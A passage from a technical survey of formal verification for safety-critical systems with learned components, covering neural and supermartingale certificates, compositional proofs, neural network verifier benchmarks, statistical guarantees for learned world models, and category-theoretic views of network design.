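One of their test systems is $\dot x = -x + xy$, $\dot y = -y$, within a distance of 100 from the origin. The simple candidate $V = x^2 + y^2$ fails because it changes at the rate $2x^2(y-1) - 2y^2$, which is $18 - 8 = 10$ at the point (3, 2), so $V$ rises there. Giving $y$ more weight, as in $V = x^2 + 2500y^2$, solves the problem. The rate is then $2x^2(y-1) - 5000y^2$. Since $y - 1$ is never more than $y^2/4$, the first term is at most $x^2y^2/2$, which is below $5000y^2$ whenever $|x| < 100$ and $y$ isn't 0. If $y = 0$, the rate is $-2x^2$, which is negative unless $x = 0$.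 A network with two hidden neurons that square their inputs can represent this function, and Abate and colleagues found a valid certificate with such a network on the third attempt.

The solver's proof covers every point in the region, so nobody has to trust the training. But the loop may never end. For the same system with a radius of 500, the two-neuron network ran out of time, one with 50 neurons succeeded in 12 seconds, and one with 200 neurons took six minutes. Every network with two hidden layers ran out of time.

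In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to systems with noise and trained the controller along with the certificate. Their *reach-avoid supermartingale* also has to fall by a fixed amount on average at each step, which ensures that the system reaches its target. The score is at most 1 at the start and at least $\lambda$ in unsafe states, so by Ville's inequality the system reaches the target safely with probability at least $1 - 1/\lambda$. To check the network, they test a slightly stricter condition at the points of a fine grid. The extra strictness covers the points in between, because they know the maximum rate at which the network's output can change.

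*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), from the same group, tests a compositional version. A simulated robot has to cross a square of nine rooms without touching a wall, while noise disturbs its motion. With a single controller for the whole route, the robot sometimes hit walls, and the method found no certificate. The group then trained a separate controller for each move between rooms and certified a route made of three moves. Each move has a guaranteed success rate of between 61% and 75%. Multiplying the three rates gives a guarantee of only 33% for the whole route, although none of the simulated paths in the paper hits a wall.

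*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), which ARIA partly funded, has the strongest results on scale. It verifies digital hardware, where the specification must hold for every possible input and there are no probabilities. One small example is a buffer that should become full again and again. The certificate is essentially a whole number that falls at every step until the buffer is next full. Since a whole number can't keep falling forever, the buffer must eventually fill.

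| Work | Systems | Certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues (2020) | Four deterministic systems with two or three variables | Network with one or two hidden layers; up to 200 neurons in a layer | 0.3 to 33 seconds each |
| Žikelić and colleagues (2023) | A robot with two position variables and noise | Network checked on a grid | Guarantees of 58% to 75% for single moves, with a limit of four hours each |
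| Giacobbe and colleagues (2024) | 194 tasks from ten hardware designs | Network with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons | 93% solved within five hours each |

The better of two commercial tools solved 80% of the hardware tasks. Training usually took less than five minutes, and on 97% of the tasks the solver's check took longer than the training. The method solved none of the ten tasks for one design, a video controller, because the training got stuck.

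Reinforcement learning could make a separate search for $V$ unnecessary. It often involves estimating a *value function*, the total reward expected from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with suitable rewards, the maximum possible value minus the actual value is a certificate. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step once it reaches its goal, where it stays, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. The value is 10 at the goal, 8.1 two steps away and 7.29 three steps away, so the gap to the maximum shrinks as the robot approaches. The theorem covers continuous systems, but the experiments used small finite grids and calculated the values by solving equations. These certificates also prove only that something happens with probability 1, so they can't establish a probability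 limit such as one in a million.

### Combining certificates

A certificate for a whole plant is a function of all its components' states, which makes it hard to find. It would be easier to find a small certificate for each component and combine them. Capucci and Myers (2026) use category theory to work out when combining them is valid, in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*.

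They begin with systems that move in steps and have safe and unsafe states. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. If a component is in a safe state and its input meets the assumption, its next state must be safe, and every safe state must produce an output that meets the guarantee. The theorem says that the whole plant has the same kind of certificate if the wiring meets two conditions:

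- The components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the plant's outside inputs, imply each component's own assumption.
- The components' guarantees imply the plant's guarantee.

This reasoning is sound even when components depend on each other. Suppose a tank stays below 50 degrees as long as its heater is on low, and a controller keeps the heater on low as long as the tank is below 50 degrees. The argument is not circular, because each component's output depends only on its present state, and its input affects only its next state. If both components are safe now, both are safe one step later, and so on.

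For ordinary differential equations, Lyapunov functions replace the yes-or-no conditions. In a simplified form of the theorem, component $i$ has a function $V_i$, a measure $\alpha_i$ of the size of its input and a measure $\gamma_i$ of the size of its output, with

$$\dot V_i \le \alpha_i(\text{input}_i) - V_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma_i(\text{output}_i) \le V_i.$$

The wiring must satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i(\text{input}_i) \;\le\; \alpha(\text{outside input}) + \kappa\Big(\sum_i \gamma_i(\text{output}_i)\Big)$$

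for some increasing function $\kappa$, called the *slack*. Adding up the inequalities shows that $V = \sum_i V_i$ satisfies

$$\dot V \le \alpha(\text{outside input}) - \big(V - \kappa(V)\big).$$

If $r - \kappa(r)$ increases steadily from zero without limit as $r$ increases, the plant is *input-to-state stable*. Small disturbances then cause only small deviations, and the plant settles once they stop.

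The smallest example in the paper is one system feeding another. (The printed condition on the slack swaps the two systems' labels.) For instance, let $x$ and $y$ be two tanks' deviations from their target temperatures, where an outside disturbance $a$ affects the first tank and the first affects the second:

$$\dot x = -x + a, \qquad \dot y = -y + \tfrac12 x.$$

With $V_1 = x^2$ we get $\dot V_1 = -2x^2 + 2ax \le a^2 - x^2$, and with $V_2 = y^2$ we get $\dot V_2 \le \tfrac14 x^2 - y^2$. The second tank's input therefore has size $x^2/4$, a quarter of the size of the first tank's output, so $\kappa(r) = r/4$ is enough. This gives $\dot V \le a^2 - \tfrac34 V$, so the pair is stable.

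If the second equation contains $2x$ instead of $\tfrac12 x$, the slack becomes $4r$ and the test fails, although the tanks are still stable. Rescaling $V_2$ to $y^2/8$ reduces the slack to $r/2$, and the test succeeds. So even with the theorem, someone has to find compatible functions. Rescaling can't make an unstable system pass, though. If the tanks heat each other with strength 2, their temperatures grow without bound, and the test fails at every scale.

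The Lyapunov theorem doesn't cover systems with noise. The version for safe and unsafe states covers Markov processes, but its conditions are either true or false, so it gives no bound on a small probability of harm. Capucci and Myers leave supermartingale certificates and practical software to future work.

Control engineers have a version for noisy systems that doesn't use category theory. *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates* (2021) combines certificates for the parts of a large network into one for the whole. It requires *small-gain conditions*, which limit how strongly the parts affect each other, much as the slack does. *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Certificates for Large-Scale Stochastic Switched Systems* (2020) does the same for systems that switch between modes. Both papers bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state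 within a limited period and include case studies.

The categorical version is more general because it treats several kinds of system and any wiring pattern in the same way. Capucci and Myers also prove that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to a detailed model if a suitable map exists from the detailed model to the simplified one. ARIA wants this kind of reuse, but the theory doesn't yet support it for the probabilities in ARIA's specifications.

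Noise also brings back the problem of shared causes. Suppose two tanks follow the original random walk, with scores $V_1$ and $V_2$. The sum $V_1 + V_2$ gives an upper bound of 0.0004 on the probability that at least one tank reaches 10. This bound holds however the tanks' random changes are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

If harm occurs only when both tanks are at 10 at the same time, the product $V_1V_2$ gives a much smaller bound, about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, but only if the tanks change independently. If the same random events drive both, the average of $V_1V_2$ rises by 76% at each step, and the true probability is 0.0002. A checker would reject the product in that case, provided the model includes the shared events. An engineer therefore still has to establish independence before using redundancy to justify the smaller bound.

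### How far certificates get around intractability

The true probability of eventual harm, as a function of the starting state, meets all three conditions on $V$. It is also the smallest function that does, because every valid $V$ is at least as large by Ville's inequality. Finding the best certificate is therefore as hard as exact inference from every state. Certificates save work only when a simpler function also meets the conditions and gives a low enough bound at the starting state.

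Such a function may not exist, or nobody may be able to find it. For example, in the coin-flip model of a logical formula with $n$ variables, if satisfying the formula counts as unsafe, a certificate with a starting score below $2^{-n}$ proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. If every safe system had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof, which few complexity theorists believe.

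*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) states that its certificates, like most in the literature, are incomplete, meaning that a system can meet its specification without having one. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls finding the certificate the "practical crux" of the approach. AI could help find certificates, as with other proofs that a program can check.

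Checking also gets harder as systems grow, because the number of grid points increases exponentially with the number of variables. Tools that divide the state space into cells have the same problem. Solvers avoid the grid, but according to *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), they don't scale to large networks.

The guarantees from learned certificates also fall far short of a one-in-a-million probability of failure. Under the basic bound of $1/\lambda$, the score would have to climb from 1 at the start to a million in the unsafe states, and such a steep function needs a very fine grid. Žikelić and colleagues reduce the problem with a tighter bound that also uses the smallest number of steps in which the system could reach an unsafe state. In their example with $\lambda = 100$, it lowers the bound on failure from 1% to about 0.14%.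 Working with the logarithm of the score could help more. For the tank that tends to cool, $V$ grows exponentially with temperature, so its logarithm is a straight line.

Certificates can sometimes replace conditioning too. If a thermometer shows that the tank is at most 2 degrees above normal, the probability of reaching 10 is at most $V(2)$, or about 0.001, with no need to calculate a posterior. This works less well when an observation is only evidence of a hidden cause. Suppose an operator sees that the main pump has stopped. The worst case is a power outage, in which the backup is certainly down too. The worst-case bound on the probability that the backup is down is therefore 1, while conditioning gives 0.69.

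## Neural networks as parts of a formal model

A learned certificate doesn't have to be trusted, because a solver checks it. Networks that belong to the plant or to its model need more care. A proof about a neural controller applies to the program that will actually run, but a network that represents part of the plant in the world model, such as a pump or a camera, is an approximation fitted to data and can be wrong in ways that no analysis of the network reveals. Tools for verifying controllers have improved quickly, but they can't establish whether a learned world model is accurate.

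### Networks as kernels

A feed-forward network computes its output in one pass through layers of simple units called neurons. It gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so it is a deterministic kernel. A classifier usually ends with a *softmax* step, which turns a score $z_i$ for each label into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2 for "pump stopped" and 0 for "pump running" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier is a random kernel if the system draws a label from these probabilities, and deterministic if the system always picks the label with the highest score.

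A language model is a kernel $k$ from the text so far to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, copy the text so far, feed one copy to $k$, and attach the resulting token to the other copy. Doing this $n$ times gives a kernel from a prompt $s$ to continuations:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} k(t_i \mid s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This definition is short because it needs only composition and copying. But the matrix it defines is far too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ possible continuations of 100 tokens.

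Ammann calls including neural networks "less a semantic challenge than a practical one", because a neural network is a continuous function and ARIA's language should already cover such functions. To address the practical challenge, Ammann wants the language to expose a network's tensor structure (its layers as arrays of numbers) so that algorithms can use it.

For controllers this seems nearly right. Some networks contain step functions and so aren't continuous, but they are still measurable, which is all a kernel requires. Rounding is more awkward, because a network's file defines a function on real numbers, while computers run it with rounded ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports inputs that violated a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. A careful semantics would therefore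 have to include the machine's arithmetic.

### Bounds for a two-neuron controller

Suppose a network controls the heater of a tank. Its input $x$ is how many degrees too cold the tank is, and its output $y$ is the heater's power in kilowatts. It has two neurons of the most common type, the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$y = \text{relu}(x+1) - \text{relu}(x-1), \qquad \text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

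The power is 0 when the tank is more than a degree too warm, and 2 when it is more than a degree too cold. The specification is that $y$ never exceeds 2.1 for any $x$ between −2 and 2. This is obvious from the formula, but it wouldn't be with thousands of neurons, and testing can't cover every input. *Bound propagation* pushes the whole range of inputs through the network at once:

1. Use intervals. Since $x+1$ lies between −1 and 3, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. The second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. So $y$ is at most 3, which is true but too weak.
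2. Use straight lines, to keep track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same $x$. On this range the first neuron's output is at most $\frac34(x+2)$, and the second's is at least $a(x-1)$ for any $a$ from 0 to 1. Therefore
$$y \le \left(\tfrac34 - a\right)x + \tfrac32 + a.$$
With $a = 0$ or $a = 1$ the bound is still 3, but $a = \frac34$ makes $x$ disappear and gives 2.25.
3. Split the range at $x = 1$, where the second neuron switches on. Below 1, the second neuron's output is 0 and the first's is at most $\frac23(x+2)$, so $y \le 2$. Above 1, both neurons are on and $y = (x+1) - (x-1) = 2$. This proves the specification.

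The last step, *branch and bound*, splits the problem whenever the bounds are too weak and bounds each piece separately. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, does this on graphics processors and chooses slopes such as $a$ by gradient ascent. But $n$ neurons that might switch can produce $2^n$ pieces. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of logical formulas encoded as ReLU networks, so the argument that showed exact inference is hard applies here too.

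The same method can bound a probability. Suppose $x$ is uniform between −2 and 2 and we want the probability that the power exceeds 1.5. If we cut the range into four equal cells, bound propagation proves that the power stays below 1.5 in the lower two, so the probability is at most 0.5. With eight cells, it proves that the power is at most 1.5 in five of them, and the bound falls to 0.375, which is the true value. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does for GuBPI.

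### How large a network can be

In VNN-COMP, a tool solves a task by proving the property or finding a counterexample within the time limit. The table's 2026 results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), and its 2025 results come from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Solved by the best tool |
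|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% (2026) |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 100% (2026) |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% (2026), up from 64.5% (2025) |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% (2025) |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% (2025) |

In a narrow sense, verifiers have already reached the $10^8$ parameters on ARIA's wish list. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 properties for VGG-16, which exceeds that size, and refuted the other.

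But the parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 tasks change only one pixel. Although the vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, the best tool failed on more than a third of their tasks, in which every pixel could change by 1/255 of its range. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these tasks, had removed the easy ones. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own bounds.

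These properties are also local. They guarantee that small changes to one particular image won't change its label, but not that the label is right or that the next image will be labeled correctly. The control-system tasks come closer to what ARIA needs. They combine the system's dynamics, its controller and a learned certificate into a single network, so one pass covers one step of the whole system from every state in a bounded region. These systems have two to six state variables.

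Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One CIFAR-10 classifier in the 2026 report labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66% stay correct when pixels change by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design is 57% accurate, with proofs for only 35%. Even for six networks trained this way, 5% of 60,000 tasks hit the 1,000-second limit.

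Frontier language models are far beyond the reach of verification. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, or 10,000 times ARIA's target. The main obstacle may be that nobody knows how to write "the answer is harmless" as a set of inequalities on a network's output. The closest benchmark in the competition tests whether a classifier recognises, for example, a user asking if they are talking to a robot. An unverified language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input, which has about 4,000 parameters. The range of inputs is a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. In 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 647 of 1,080 boxes. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

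Verification tools can also be wrong when they report a proof. In 2025, one benchmark had a hidden counterexample in each of its 50 tasks, yet NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check, which is what ARIA means by a certificate. This would matter more as AI writes more of the tools. Vibecheck's developers used Claude Code to build their verifier in two months, and it took second place in 2026.

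### From the network to the whole plant

Knowing that the heater's power stays below 2.1 kW is useful only as a step in a proof about the tank. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a language of the same name for connecting the two. An engineer writes the specification once, in the units of the problem, and gives only the network's type, not its weights. The heater's specification looks roughly like this:

```
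@network heater : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property withinLimit =
  forall x . -2 <= x ! 0 and x ! 0 <= 2
             => heater x ! 0 <= 2.1
```

Here `x ! 0` is the first entry of the tensor `x`. Vehicle compiles the property into one form for training the network and another for a verifier. It can then export the property to a proof assistant, where it can be used as a fact about the network in a proof about the rest of the system. This is assume-guarantee reasoning again, so an engineer can retrain the network without changing the proof about the tank, as long as the new network still satisfies the property. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) shows how to do this in a proof assistant the user chooses, with a car controller as its example.

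Vehicle has types for real numbers, Booleans and tensors but none for distributions, so a claim such as "the tank overheats with probability below one in a million" has to be stated later, in the proof assistant. Formal libraries of kernels, such as the one in Mathlib, could supply the probability theory, but someone would have to build the connection.

Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, who both worked on Vehicle, lead the project "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML" in ARIA's programme. Such a logic is needed for training because a property that is only true or false gives an optimiser no direction in which to improve. Training therefore uses a number instead, such as $\max(0,\, y - 2.1)$ for the amount by which the power exceeds its limit. Combining these numbers is difficult when a specification has several parts. If "and" means adding the violations,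 then stating a requirement twice doubles its weight, although repetition changes nothing in ordinary logic. If "and" means taking the larger violation, the optimiser gets no signal from the smaller one. A good foundation would make clear which laws of logic each choice keeps. The verifier is still necessary because a violation of zero on the training inputs isn't a proof.

The other ARIA project on networks, Stefano Gogioso's "Hyper-optimised Tensor Contraction for Neural Networks Verification", has closed. *Tensor contraction* means multiplying arrays of numbers and summing over the indices they share, which is also how one evaluates a string diagram of finite kernels. "Hyper-optimised" methods automatically search for an order of summation that needs little computation. With suitable discrete inputs, contraction could in principle give the exact probability that a network violates a specification,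 whereas bound propagation gives only a bound.

The obstacle is treewidth, which is at least 250 if every neuron in one layer of 250 feeds every neuron in the next. Even if each neuron had only two possible values, exact contraction by the treewidth method would need tables with about $10^{75}$ entries, whatever the order. Contraction looks more promising for networks with narrow layers or sparse connections. Exposing tensor structure, as Ammann wants, helps only when the network has structure to exploit.

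### When the network is part of the world model

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks already include a learned model of part of the environment. In one, a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion of a quadrotor drone, and the task is to prove that a neural controller stabilises the drone. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 tasks in 2025, proving 68 properties and refuting 12. In another, the controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, which a *generator* network produces from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. Attaching the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 tasks in 2025.

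This is a clever approach, since nobody can write down a formula for every picture of a runway. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training photographs contained no snow, a proof about the combined network gives no reason to trust the controller on a snowy runway. The drone's network has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a proof about the network applies to the original equations only if there is a known bound on the difference between them.

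Neither example is a probabilistic model. The two numbers for the surroundings range over an interval, and the specification must hold for every value. In 2023 Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues, including Radu Calinescu, who now leads an ARIA theory project, took a more probabilistic approach to the taxiing aircraft. They replaced the camera and perception network with a single table, estimated from test images, of how often the network gives each answer in each true situation. This table is a finite kernel, so they could put it into a Markov chain and analyse the chain with a probabilistic model checker.

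This approach works regardless of the network's size, since a network with a billion parameters and three possible answers still gives a table with three columns. But it can leave out a shared cause. If the model draws a new error for every image, it treats the errors in successive frames as independent, although fog that hides the runway in one frame will probably hide it in the next. This is the same mistake as modeling a separate power outage for each pump, and it has the same fix, which here means adding a variable for fog and copying it to every frame.

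The sceptics' deeper objection to all these learned models is that they are fitted to data, so where the data were thin, a proof about the model is not evidence about the world. Suppose a ReLU network learns how a water tank behaves from measurements between 20 and 60 degrees. Far enough outside that range its predictions follow straight lines, so it will still predict liquid water at 120 degrees. A verifier can prove theorems about these predictions, but the proofs don't show how real water behaves. Models written by hand also have parameters fitted to data, but a law such as the conservation of energy gives a reason to expect the model to hold beyond the measurements.

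The difficulty is a lack of evidence that the network's meaning matches the plant. This is neither a semantic nor a practical difficulty in Ammann's sense, because the meaning is clear and a verifier might handle the network easily. Ammann's remark, however, is about neural controllers, where this problem doesn't arise for the network itself.

### Guarantees from data

Statistics can supply some of this evidence. A *PAC bound* (for "probably approximately correct") limits a model's true error rate using its error rate on a fresh sample. If the model makes a fraction $\hat e$ of errors on $n$ independent examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples, its true error rate is at most

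$$\hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a network misses 1% of 10,000 test images of a stopped pump. With 95% confidence, it misses at most 2.2% of such images. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% only increases the bound to 3.6%, but halving the margin between the bound and the measured 1% takes four times as many images.

*Conformal prediction* puts a margin around each prediction. Suppose a model predicts a tank's temperature, and we record the size of its error on 99 fresh examples. If the 95th smallest error is 0.6 degrees, then the next error will be at most 0.6 degrees with probability at least 95%. This is true if all 100 examples come from the same source, because the new error is then equally likely to have any rank among them, so it is one of the 95 smallest with probability at least 95/100. The guarantee holds for any network, however large or badly trained, although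 a bad one will get a wide margin. For a failure probability of one in a million, however, the method needs at least 999,999 examples.

NNV, one of the tools in VNN-COMP, offers a conformal method for networks too large for its exact ones. In 2025 it reported 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed for tiny rounding errors in checking counterexamples, 19 of those 190 turned out to be wrong. One might expect an error rate of that order from a probabilistic guarantee, though a bug could also explain it. Either way, such an answer shouldn't be used in a safety proof as if it held for every input.

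Both methods assume that future examples come from the same source as the test examples, which is exactly what the objection denies. We can work out how much this matters. Let $e(x)$ be the model's error in state $x$, let $P$ be the distribution of states in the data, and let $Q$ be their distribution once the new controller is running. If no state is more than $C$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then

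$$\sum_x Q(x)\,e(x) \;\le\; C \sum_x P(x)\,e(x).$$

Suppose the tank was above 45 degrees in 1% of the data, and the new controller keeps it there half the time to save energy. If the distribution of temperatures within each range stays the same, both above and below 45, $C$ is 50, so an average error of 0.001 could become 0.05. If the data contain no temperatures above 45, no finite $C$ exists, so there is no bound. Optimising a controller against the learned model makes this worse, because the controller will tend to steer towards states where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

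PAC and conformal guarantees also don't match the rule that errors add under composition. That rule uses the distance between kernels for the worst input, while these guarantees are averages over inputs. A 95% guarantee can hold even if the model is always wrong above 45 degrees, provided such temperatures are rare in the data. A language that lets users attach error bounds to boxes would therefore have to record whether each bound is worst-case or average.

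### Keeping the plant where the data are

A better reply to the objection is to prove that the plant stays in familiar territory. Let $R$ be the range from 20 to 60 degrees, and suppose that for every state in $R$ the learned kernel is within total variation distance $e$ of the real one. If the modelled plant leaves $R$ within $T$ steps with probability at most $p$, then the real plant leaves it with probability at most

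$$p + Te.$$

This holds because we can freeze every run when it first leaves $R$. The real and modelled kernels then agree exactly outside $R$, and each step inside $R$ adds an error of at most $e$. The model can therefore be completely wrong at 120 degrees without affecting the result. With $p = 0.001$, $e = 0.00001$ and 100 steps, the bound is 0.002.

The main difficulty is bounding $e$ for every state in $R$, because data alone can't provide such a bound. It also requires an assumption, such as that the plant's behaviour changes no faster than some known rate between one measured temperature and the next. This is easy to accept when temperature is the only variable, but with ten variables, measuring even ten levels of each would mean covering $10^{10}$ combinations.

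Describing $R$ is also hard when the input is an image rather than a temperature. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes letting specifications refer to a second network, which can restrict the property to inputs that resemble the data. The verifier then has to handle both networks. The second network is also learned, so it may wrongly reject an image, which then falls outside the proof without anyone noticing.

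The runtime monitor that Ammann recommends could switch to the backup controller whenever the plant leaves $R$. Unlike the offline proof, it uses the real plant's measurements, but it depends on working sensors and a backup that can recover from the edge of $R$. The proof for the backup should avoid using the learned model, or the same error could invalidate both proofs. If a model gives a disaster a probability of one in a million when the true figure is one in a thousand, a monitor can't detect the error before it has a lot of data or a disaster occurs.

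The simplest defence is to check only the network's interface. A relay that cuts the heater off above 2.1 kW guarantees the specification for a network of any size. In the diagram, the engineer replaces the network with a box that may output anything from 0 to 2.1 kW, which is the nondeterminism that ARIA wants its language to support. The rest of the proof must then hold for the worst behaviour within those limits, so it can show that the tank never overheats but not that it stays warm. This defence helps very little for a camera, because the worst behaviour its interface allows is reporting that the pump is running when it has stopped.

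## Category theory as a way to design neural networks

With a proved bound or a relay, engineers can treat a neural network as a box with known limits. Some category theorists argue that the mathematics used to join kernels can also be used to describe what is inside a network, and even to design new ones. If they are right, learned parts would fit naturally into ARIA's language.

The claim that category theory can help design neural networks has three versions, from weakest to strongest. A *description* translates an existing network into categorical terms. An *explanation* shows that some feature of the network, such as two weights being equal, follows from a simpler requirement. A *design* derives a new network from a requirement, and that network then has to work better than the alternatives. Most of the published work is description. There are a few good explanations and little evidence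 for design.

### Training in pieces

*Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) applies category theory to training. Suppose one algorithm learns functions from $A$ to $B$ and another learns functions from $B$ to $C$. If we train them as a chain on pairs $(a, c)$, the data don't contain the target in $B$ that the first algorithm needs. The paper therefore gives each algorithm a *request function*, which computes a target for whatever comes before it. A *learner* consists of a set of parameters, a function that computes the output, a rule for updating the parameters, and a request function.

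For example, let the first layer multiply its input by $p = 2$ and the second by $q = 0.5$. For an input of 1 and a target of 3, the network outputs 1. If the error is half the squared difference, its slope with respect to the second layer's input is $0.5 \times (1 - 3) = -1$. The second layer's input is 2, and the request is this input minus the slope, or $2 - (-1) = 3$. The first layer then trains on the pair (1, 3), and the slope of its error with respect to $p$ is $1 \times (2 - 3) = -1$. Differentiating the error of the whole network with respect to $p$ also gives $(1 - 3) \times 0.5 \times 1 = -1$, so a step size of 0.1 raises $p$ to 2.1 either way.

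Fong and colleagues prove that the two routes always agree for differentiable functions with a fixed step size, if the slope of the error determines the target. Squared error meets this condition. Absolute error doesn't, because its slope depends only on whether the output was too high or too low. In categorical terms, gradient descent is a *functor*, a translation from one category to another that preserves composition.

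*Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021), which Zanasi co-wrote, rebuilds this from more general parts. These include an abstract derivative and the *lens*, a pair of maps, one that computes an output and one that carries information backwards. *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the derivative has to be a reverse derivative, because training starts from an output and needs a change in the parameters. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024) notes that the same scheme can train Boolean circuits, which have no slopes in the ordinary sense.

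This explains well why people can train a network piece by piece, and it would apply to any differentiable part of a world model. But it takes the network's layout as given. It also doesn't guarantee that training works, since the definition of a learner doesn't require that updates improve anything.

### Weight sharing from symmetry

Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) moved from training to architecture in *Position*. They call categorical deep learning "an algebraic theory of all architectures" and want one theory to cover both the constraints a network should satisfy and the operations that implement it. Their simplest case is symmetry.

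Suppose three identical tanks stand in a ring, and one layer of a network predicts their next temperatures from their present ones. A linear layer is a matrix $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of tank $j$ in the prediction for tank $i$. Because the tanks are identical, it shouldn't matter which one we number first. Let $S$ shift every value one place round the ring, so that $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ becomes $(x_3, x_1, x_2)$. Then shifting the inputs and applying the layer should give the same result as applying the layer and shifting the outputs:

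$$W(Sx) = S(Wx).$$

The shifts form a *group*, a collection of reversible operations that we can combine, and they *act* on both the inputs and the outputs. A map that satisfies this equation is a *homomorphism* between the two actions. Row $i$ of each side is

$$W_{i1}x_3 + W_{i2}x_1 + W_{i3}x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{i-1,1}x_1 + W_{i-1,2}x_2 + W_{i-1,3}x_3,$$

where row 0 means row 3. The two must be equal for every $x$, so $W_{i2} = W_{i-1,1}$, $W_{i3} = W_{i-1,2}$ and $W_{i1} = W_{i-1,3}$. Each weight equals the one diagonally above it to the left, wrapping round at the edges:

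$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & b & c \\ c & a & b \\ b & c & a \end{pmatrix}.$$

Nine weights have become three, one for the tank itself and one for each neighbour. This is a convolution, the central operation in most image classifiers. Gavranović and colleagues work through the case of two pixels and note that the pattern holds for any number.

The symmetry therefore explains the weight sharing, but *geometric deep learning*, an earlier theory based on groups, already gave this explanation, and convolutional networks are decades older than either theory. The symmetry is also an assumption about the plant. If one tank stands next to a furnace, no choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ can represent the furnace's effect on it.

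### Recurrent networks and lists

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state. Groups don't cover this, because adding an item to a list isn't a reversible operation that leaves the list looking the same. Gavranović and colleagues use the structure of lists instead. A list is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list, so a starting state $s_0$ and a step function are enough to process any list:

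$$f(\text{empty}) = s_0, \qquad f(x \text{ followed by } r) = \text{step}(x, f(r)).$$

Programmers call $f$ a *fold*. Suppose a tank's readings, newest first, are 44, 42 and 40 degrees. If the starting state is 40 and each step averages the reading with the state, the state goes from 40 to 41 to 42.5.

These equations generalise the symmetry condition. Adding an item and then applying $f$ gives the same result as applying $f$ and then taking a step. Only one $f$ satisfies the equations for a given step function, or *cell*, so the cell determines the whole network.

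The network uses the same parameters for a learned cell at every step. In a string diagram, the parameters are an extra wire copied to every cell, just as the power supply's state is copied to both pumps. Gavranović and colleagues prove that the operations for copying and discarding parameters follow from their algebraic conditions. The general correspondence between cells and the full networks they generate is still a conjecture.

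The theory doesn't determine what goes inside the cell. Long short-term memory networks replaced plain recurrent ones in many applications because their cells have gates that protect the stored state. Both are folds, so the theory doesn't explain why one works better.

### Attention and agents

*Attention* is the layer that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, with weights that depend on their content. Gavranović and colleagues treat it only as a case that geometric deep learning already covers, since reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. For a linear layer on three inputs, requiring this symmetry for every reordering instead of only for shifts forces $b = c$. Attention isn't linear but has the same symmetry. Many other layers have it too, including one that replaces every token with the average, so symmetry can't explain why attention works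 better than averaging.

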